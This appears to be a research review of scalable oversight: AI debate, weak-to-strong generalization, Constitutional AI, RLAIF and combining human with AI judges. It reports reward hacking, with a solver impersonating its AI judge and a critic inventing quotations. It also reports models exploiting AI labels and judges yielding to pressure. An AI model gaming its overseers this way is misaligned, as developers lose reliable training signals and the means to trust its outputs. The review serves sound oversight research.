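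Researchers have also worried about obfuscated arguments. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and a model can identify the conclusion as false but not find the faulty step. Any given step has a 99% chance of being sound, so a rater who checks only a few will probably accept the proof. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues meant to reduce this problem, but the proposal is theoretical.

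### Two models argue and a person decides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two equally capable models defend different answers to the same question. Over several rounds, each model argues for its own answer and attacks the other's. A judge then picks a winner, which gets the reward in training. In the original version, the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has to check only one small part of it. Most experiments have instead let the judge read the whole exchange.

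Debate depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. A debater with a false answer has to defend claims that don't fit together, and an equally skilled opponent should be able to show where they fail. If so, honesty is the best way to win, and the judge doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had the story, and a tool checked whether each quotation was real. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

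| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the wrong one. With a single adviser, more persuasion made the judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in its review of earlier experiments that judges also tend to agree more with a stronger adviser, whether it is right or wrong. An ordinary chatbot that explains its answer to a rater is more like the single adviser than a debate.

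However, these judges lacked only the story, and verified quotations gave them part of it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quote-verification tool, a debater could have invented a different plot and the judge could not have known. Their models had also been trained with RLHF, which may have made them better at arguing for true answers than for false ones.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models standing in for the human judges. Debate produced more accurate judgements than a single adviser on every task, but this is a low bar because the adviser was wrong half of the time. In a harder test, against judges who answered alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise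 its advantage was small or absent.

They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real chatbot would. Judges were as easily convinced when the adviser chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. In a debate, judges were much better at resisting wrong choices, but they accepted slightly fewer correct ones.

### Human judges and newer models

Early debate experiments on similar reading questions, with people as both debaters and judges, found no improvement. Two more recent studies with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject many already had strong opinions about. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard from a single adviser.

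Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read one short debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while in the group with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

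The gain looks larger than it is, because the debate group started below 50%, and a debate that only confused people into choosing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%. But other participants read a debate before discussing it with a group, and when Carro and colleagues combined them with the first set, 61.3% chose correctly after the debate, which is more than confusion can explain. Still, nearly four in ten people picked the false statement after a model had argued against it.

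Combining judgements helped more than discussion did. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate in small groups barely changed accuracy, which was 62.2% compared with 63.0%. AI judges had mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

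These debaters were stronger than those of 2024, but they still weren't beyond human understanding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games. For the same gap in strength between the overseer and the supervised system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

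### When debaters learn to win

In most of these tests, the models debated without learning from the result. Training could help them find better arguments for the truth, or better tricks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so the judge was not a person but a smaller AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged during training.

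One copy of a stronger Gemini model solved a problem and another criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to evaluate the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Staying near the peak matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

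The critic behaved less well. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge was biased towards length. With a limit, it often pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over wording. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was right, despite instructions to do so. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply partly offset this.

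Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the set-ups differed, because the model in that study had largely mastered its easier problems before training. They think this led the researchers to handicap the model by limiting how long it could reason.

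Another experiment bears on whether truth has an advantage. The researchers trained a critic with the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Knowing the truth was not enough to persuade this judge. A solution written as if it came from the judge probably wouldn't fool a human, but a confident bluff might well. Nobody has yet shown how a person would fare against a critic trained for this long.

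### Training only on what people can judge

Developers could also train a model only on labels for work that people can judge, and hope that it does well on harder work too. This could work because a large model may already have most of the ability it needs, so the labels would only have to show it which task to do.

Researchers can't yet test this with people supervising a model that is better than they are at everything. Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) therefore let a small model play the part of the human. The usual procedure, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, has three steps:

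1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how good it could have been.

The performance gap recovered measures how much of the possible improvement the large model achieved despite its poor teacher:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

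Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of questions right, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%. The student has recovered 5 of the 10 points between the supervisor and that model, or 50%. At 0%, the student would only match its supervisor, and at 100%, the supervisor's mistakes would have done no harm. The debate-training experiment used a similar ratio, with training without a critic as the starting point and training on correct answers (77.3%) as the ceiling. Debate recovered about 45% of that gap.

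A student model can do better than its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student that starts at 60% accuracy, has a teacher at 70% and ends at 75%, and looks for the explanation in what each knows that the other doesn't. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of questions (1 − 0.4 × 0.3), which leaves plenty of room for the student to pass its teacher. If the teacher already knew everything the student knew, that figure would be only 70%.

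The method fails if the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with the task. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. This improved results on most of the 22 language tasks they used, but it can also make the student more confident in its own mistakes.

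Later work suggests that strong models copy many of their weak supervisors' mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a strong model trained on all of the solutions from a small Llama 2 model got 42.4% of test questions right. Training it only on solutions with the correct final answer raised this to 54.2%. With an even weaker supervisor, Gemma, the same change raised accuracy from 29.0% to 46.4%. A developer couldn't filter this way without already having the answers. But a method that didn't need them reached 53.7% with Llama 2 and 42.9% with Gemma, so at least some of the copying seems avoidable.

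Evidence on larger gaps between supervisor and student is less encouraging. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models were closer in size, though bigger students also gained more from weak supervision. All of these experiments paired two existing models, and the gap between them may be small compared with the gap between a person and the AI systems that researchers worry about.

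Another way to avoid wrong labels is to use only easy examples. A rater who can't check a long program can check many short ones, and the developer can hope that a model trained on short programs will also write sound long ones. In Hase and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), models trained on easy questions closed 70 to 100% of the performance gap between a model without such training and one trained on hard questions. Easy data could be the better choice when labels for hard questions were more expensive or contained more errors.

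Hase and colleagues caution that the benefit may begin to shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training ones. They add that the models may have seen the hard questions and their answers in the text they first trained on, and remembered the answers instead of working them out.

A more basic difficulty is that easy examples can't teach a model to be right rather than only look right to a careful person. If the rater can fully check a short program, both aims lead to the same output and the same label. They lead to different outputs only on work that the rater can't check. Experiments with small models as supervisors may also understate the risk that a model will copy its supervisor's mistakes, because a large model trained on human writing could be much better at predicting people's mistakes than at predicting a small model's.

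## Combining human and AI feedback

Raters sometimes secretly use a chatbot to judge their comparisons. Developers also use AI models as judges openly, because a model works faster than a person and costs far less. They can replace raters entirely or divide the comparisons between people and models. Dividing them gives better results than using the model alone only if people get some comparisons right that the model gets wrong.

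### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to avoid harm without any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles and had AI models apply them.

The researchers started with a chatbot trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. When a user asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers told the chatbot to criticise its answer using one of the principles and then rewrite it, and the new version advised against hacking. They repeated this four times per request, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the new answers were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the criticism made no noticeable difference.

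The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful request. A second model estimated the probability that each answer was better according to a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The reward model was trained on these probabilities, so a 60% preference taught it to score the favored answer about 0.4 higher than the other. The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

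Raters compared the new chatbot with an older one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. They found the new one less harmful at the same level of helpfulness. It also almost never dodged sensitive questions, whereas the older one often gave canned replies.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to human feedback. Raters in this test were told to prefer a harmless answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The raters whose labels trained the older chatbot had only been told to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded dodging. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than from having a model apply them. But changing the instructions for human raters means buying new labels, whereas a developer using a model can rewrite a principle and run the model again.

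The chatbot also learned to exploit the AI labels. After too much training, it scolded users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues got better results by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it assigned nearly all the probability to one option every time, which led to more extreme answers, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

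### Replacing raters altogether

Constitutional AI still used human labels for helpfulness and didn't compare human and AI labels collected for the same purpose. Lee, Phatale and colleagues made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), using Google's PaLM 2 models. RLAIF replaces the human rater with a model and leaves the other steps of RLHF unchanged.

A large PaLM 2 model labelled each pair of summaries by reading the original text and both summaries, writing out its reasons, and giving each summary a probability of being better. AI judges, especially smaller models, tend to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers therefore ran the model twice on each pair, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If the model gave a summary 70% when it came first and 50% when it came second, the label was 60%.

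They trained one small chatbot on these labels and another on existing human labels, and people judged the results.

| People's judgement | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer better than the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answer harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two chatbots directly, they had no clear preference for either one's summaries or helpfulness. Both chatbots wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length cut their win rates against that model to about 60%, but the two rates remained nearly equal.

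The reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate than the one trained on human labels at predicting which summary people would prefer (74.2% against 79.3%), but the chatbot trained with it did just as well. Part of the gap is unsurprising because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A developer therefore can't choose between human and AI labels just by checking which reward model predicts people's choices better.

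Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. At those prices, 33,000 labels would cost about $2,000 from a model and $22,000 from people. The estimate uses 2023 prices and excludes the cost of training raters. Even when the model providing the labels was no larger than the one being trained, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

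But people can easily judge a short summary of a Reddit post, so the result doesn't show that AI labels are good enough for harder work. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model that learned to fool its AI judge did so faster when the researchers weakened the judge.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on both human and AI labels. The resulting summaries beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% with human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that other ways of combining the two might work better, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved model's answers.

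### When a second judge helps

Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 pairs of answers, and each pair has one correct choice. The person is right on 75 and the model on 80.

Suppose an AI model judges 80 of 100 pairs correctly and a person judges 75 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 60 pairs and both are wrong on 5, so they agree on 65 pairs and are right on 92% of those. On the other 35, the model is right 20 times and the person 15 times. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 95 of the 100 right.

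Now suppose that all 20 of the model's errors are on pairs that the person also gets wrong. The two agree on 95 pairs, but only 79% of those shared answers are right. The model is right on the other 5, so even someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 80 right, the same as the model alone. The person adds nothing, although a developer might find 95% agreement more reassuring than 65%.

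Real errors seem to fall between these extremes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model's answer 65.3% of the time. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only the model on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either gave it would be 78.0% accurate, compared with 87% if their errors had been independent.

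Adding a second AI model would have helped less than adding people, because the two models' errors were more alike. The correlation was 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between those of people and either model. But the researchers chose tasks that a screening model got right less than 70% of the time, so people probably have less to add on easier tasks.

### Deciding who judges what

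Nobody knows in advance whom to believe. A common approach is to ask the model how confident it is and send the doubtful items to people. The change in accuracy is then

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

People can help even if they are less accurate than the model overall, provided they do better on the items they receive. This happened in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people and a model checked whether statements were factually correct. People took over whenever the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which raised accuracy from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%. If people had received a tenth of the items, they would have needed to be 16 percentage points more accurate than the model on those items to produce that gain.

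Tests on more varied tasks have found little gain from combining humans and AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined raters with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, the raters alone 49.9%, and the combination 69.3%. Raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence differed too little between right and wrong answers to identify those items.

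Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since their raters and models were about equally accurate. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the routing rule that did best in the test for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone. Some combinations improved accuracy, but a developer would have to know beforehand which ones.

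A developer can also use a reward model to find doubtful labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model labels all the pairs and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model's scores help to identify pairs that the first model probably labelled wrongly, people correct those, and the process repeats. The paper reports labels as good as fully human ones with much less human work. Because human labels are the standard to match, this result does not show that people and AI together judge better than either alone. The method would also copy any bias that the raters share.

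*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model trained on human preferences to score most answers, and a strong AI judge to score those the reward model is uncertain about. The AI judge handles unfamiliar answers better but costs too much to use on every answer.

Another way to combine human and AI feedback is to show people the model's answers, but this makes their errors overlap more with the model's, as in the second version of the example with 100 pairs. In one of Shi's tests, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet had got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that it had got wrong. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans in one dataset (81.2%, down from 89.7%).

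These figures compare separate rounds of rating, so Shi and colleagues don't claim that the assistance caused the change. In contrast, participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues did better with a chatbot than they or the chatbot did alone, perhaps because they saw the correct answer after each question.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Developers can also use human labels to measure a model's errors and correct for them. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 of those pairs, people prefer the longer answer 55% of the time and the AI judge 70% of the time. Subtracting this 15-point difference from the AI judge's result on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 55%. Collecting another 100,000 AI labels would have reduced the random error in the 70% figure but not the bias.

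*ABC-Align* (2026) applies this kind of correction to training. On mathematics problems, its advantage was largest where true labels, those known to be correct, were scarcest. But the paper cites a 2025 proof that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. This is a serious limit for the newest models, for which a clearly better judge may not exist.

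### Criteria that experts write

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain and have a model check for it, as in OpenAI's *HealthBench*. A physician might specify that an answer about chest pain must tell the user to call an ambulance, and a model can then check thousands of answers for that advice.

But models don't always apply experts' instructions well. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models using the same guidelines that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had used to label texts. The best model without built-in reasoning matched the experts' labels 68.9% of the time on average, ranging from 83.5% on one legal dataset to 46.5% on another. Asking models without built-in reasoning to think step by step usually made them slightly worse. Letting three models discuss their labels helped, although Claude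 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label even when another model was right. All of these models are now old. The experts had also agreed on the labels together, so a single expert might not have matched them every time either.

For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) developed criteria with five health organisations in India. Fifteen people who spoke Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam wrote health questions and scored chatbots' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy. AI judges also scored the answers, and their scores were very stable but fell in a narrow range. People's scores varied more and depended more on wording, missing information and small factual differences.

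A narrow range of scores does little harm if the order is right. An AI judge that gives two answers 4.6 and 4.7 ranks them the same way as a person who gives them 3 and 5. But if a developer uses the scores directly as rewards, small gaps have little weight against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and equal scores provide no signal. Some of the wider range in people's scores may come from the inconsistency found in other rating studies rather than from insight.

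These three projects tested how well models judge answers, and none compared a chatbot trained on expert-written criteria with one trained on experts' own comparisons. A list of criteria also misses any fault its writers didn't anticipate. An answer could meet every criterion on the list, including telling the user to call an ambulance, and still recommend a dangerous drug.

### Where AI judges go wrong

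A model that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of 11 models with those of humans in 20 datasets. When judging whether answers followed their instructions, GPT-4o agreed well with people on ordinary examples (a kappa of 0.84), but less well on examples designed to be misleading (0.58). On the 350 provocative conversations from *DICES*, kappa was −0.22, which is less agreement than chance would produce, perhaps partly because safety training interferes with how models answer such questions.

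On tasks with graded scores, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that models and non-experts may both rely on surface features. The models also agreed with people less on machine-generated text, the kind judged in RLHF, than on human-written text. These models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but developers still have to check an AI judge on the task they will use it for.

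Wu found that human raters rarely noticed when their choices were swapped, and also gave fifteen AI models a similar test. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. Wu then thanked it for choosing the other answer. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases.

Some models seem to have noticed the mistake only because their own explanation was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first answer with just a letter, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Three other models also did significantly worse, but six objected almost every time with or without an explanation.

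In another version, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but pressed it to change its answer. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. An AI judge usually sees each pair once and nobody argues with it, so this figure is not an error rate for AI labels. It is a warning for procedures in which the judge receives objections before its verdict becomes final, because the judge could give in to a wrong objection as easily as to a valid one and change a correct label.

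Mistakes in the software around an AI judge can do as much damage as the judge's own mistakes. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI labels. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only months after the dataset's release, when they inspected the data by hand.

### What each kind of feedback does best

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". The description of AI feedback fits the stable but narrow scores in the Indian health study. The description of human feedback understates human bias, since people also share preferences for confident, long and agreeable answers. Consistency is an advantage only when the judge is right, because a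 chatbot can exploit a stable preference for padding more easily than an erratic one.

AI labels are known to be cheap, and there is also strong evidence that models have broad knowledge. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 68.2% of a set of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the majority vote of raters. For questions that required searching for facts, the figures were 86.7% and 69.4%. A developer who can't afford specialists will often get better labels on such questions from a model than from ordinary raters.

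The evidence that people are better at spotting deception is mixed. In the same tests, the model was right more often than the majority of raters on two of the three deception datasets, by 57.8% to 42.2% and by 81.7% to 73.3%. On the third, the raters were right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%, but 60 items are too few to separate them. Shi and colleagues, however, found that people corrected the models relatively often on items about deceptive AI systems. On matters of taste, such as how much warmth a panicking presenter should get, the label is supposed to record people's preferences, so a model's predictions of those preferences can only be checked by asking people.

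Users also know things about an answer that neither the chatbot nor an AI judge can work out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, such as changing a database command that deleted inactive accounts into one that deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the answers, either unaided or with simulated user feedback.

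With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of errors, up from 86.3%, and Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%. When the feedback came from real complaints in users' conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's repairs in which only the version made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the same error itself without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. This is the same overlap of errors as in the earlier example, since the model was more likely to misjudge answers that it couldn't improve alone. Some of the errors that it needed feedback to repair may have been harder for any judge to see.

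A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had trouble. When only the version with feedback had fixed the error, it preferred that version in 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's repairs, and in 34% of those based on real complaints. Ties seem to count as failures, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 34% is also uncertain because the AI model that decided which repairs had worked agreed only weakly with a human checker on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, versus 0.81 for the inserted errors).

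Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this explains why some earlier studies found user feedback unhelpful. Those studies also relied on AI judges, which may have missed improvements that came from the feedback.
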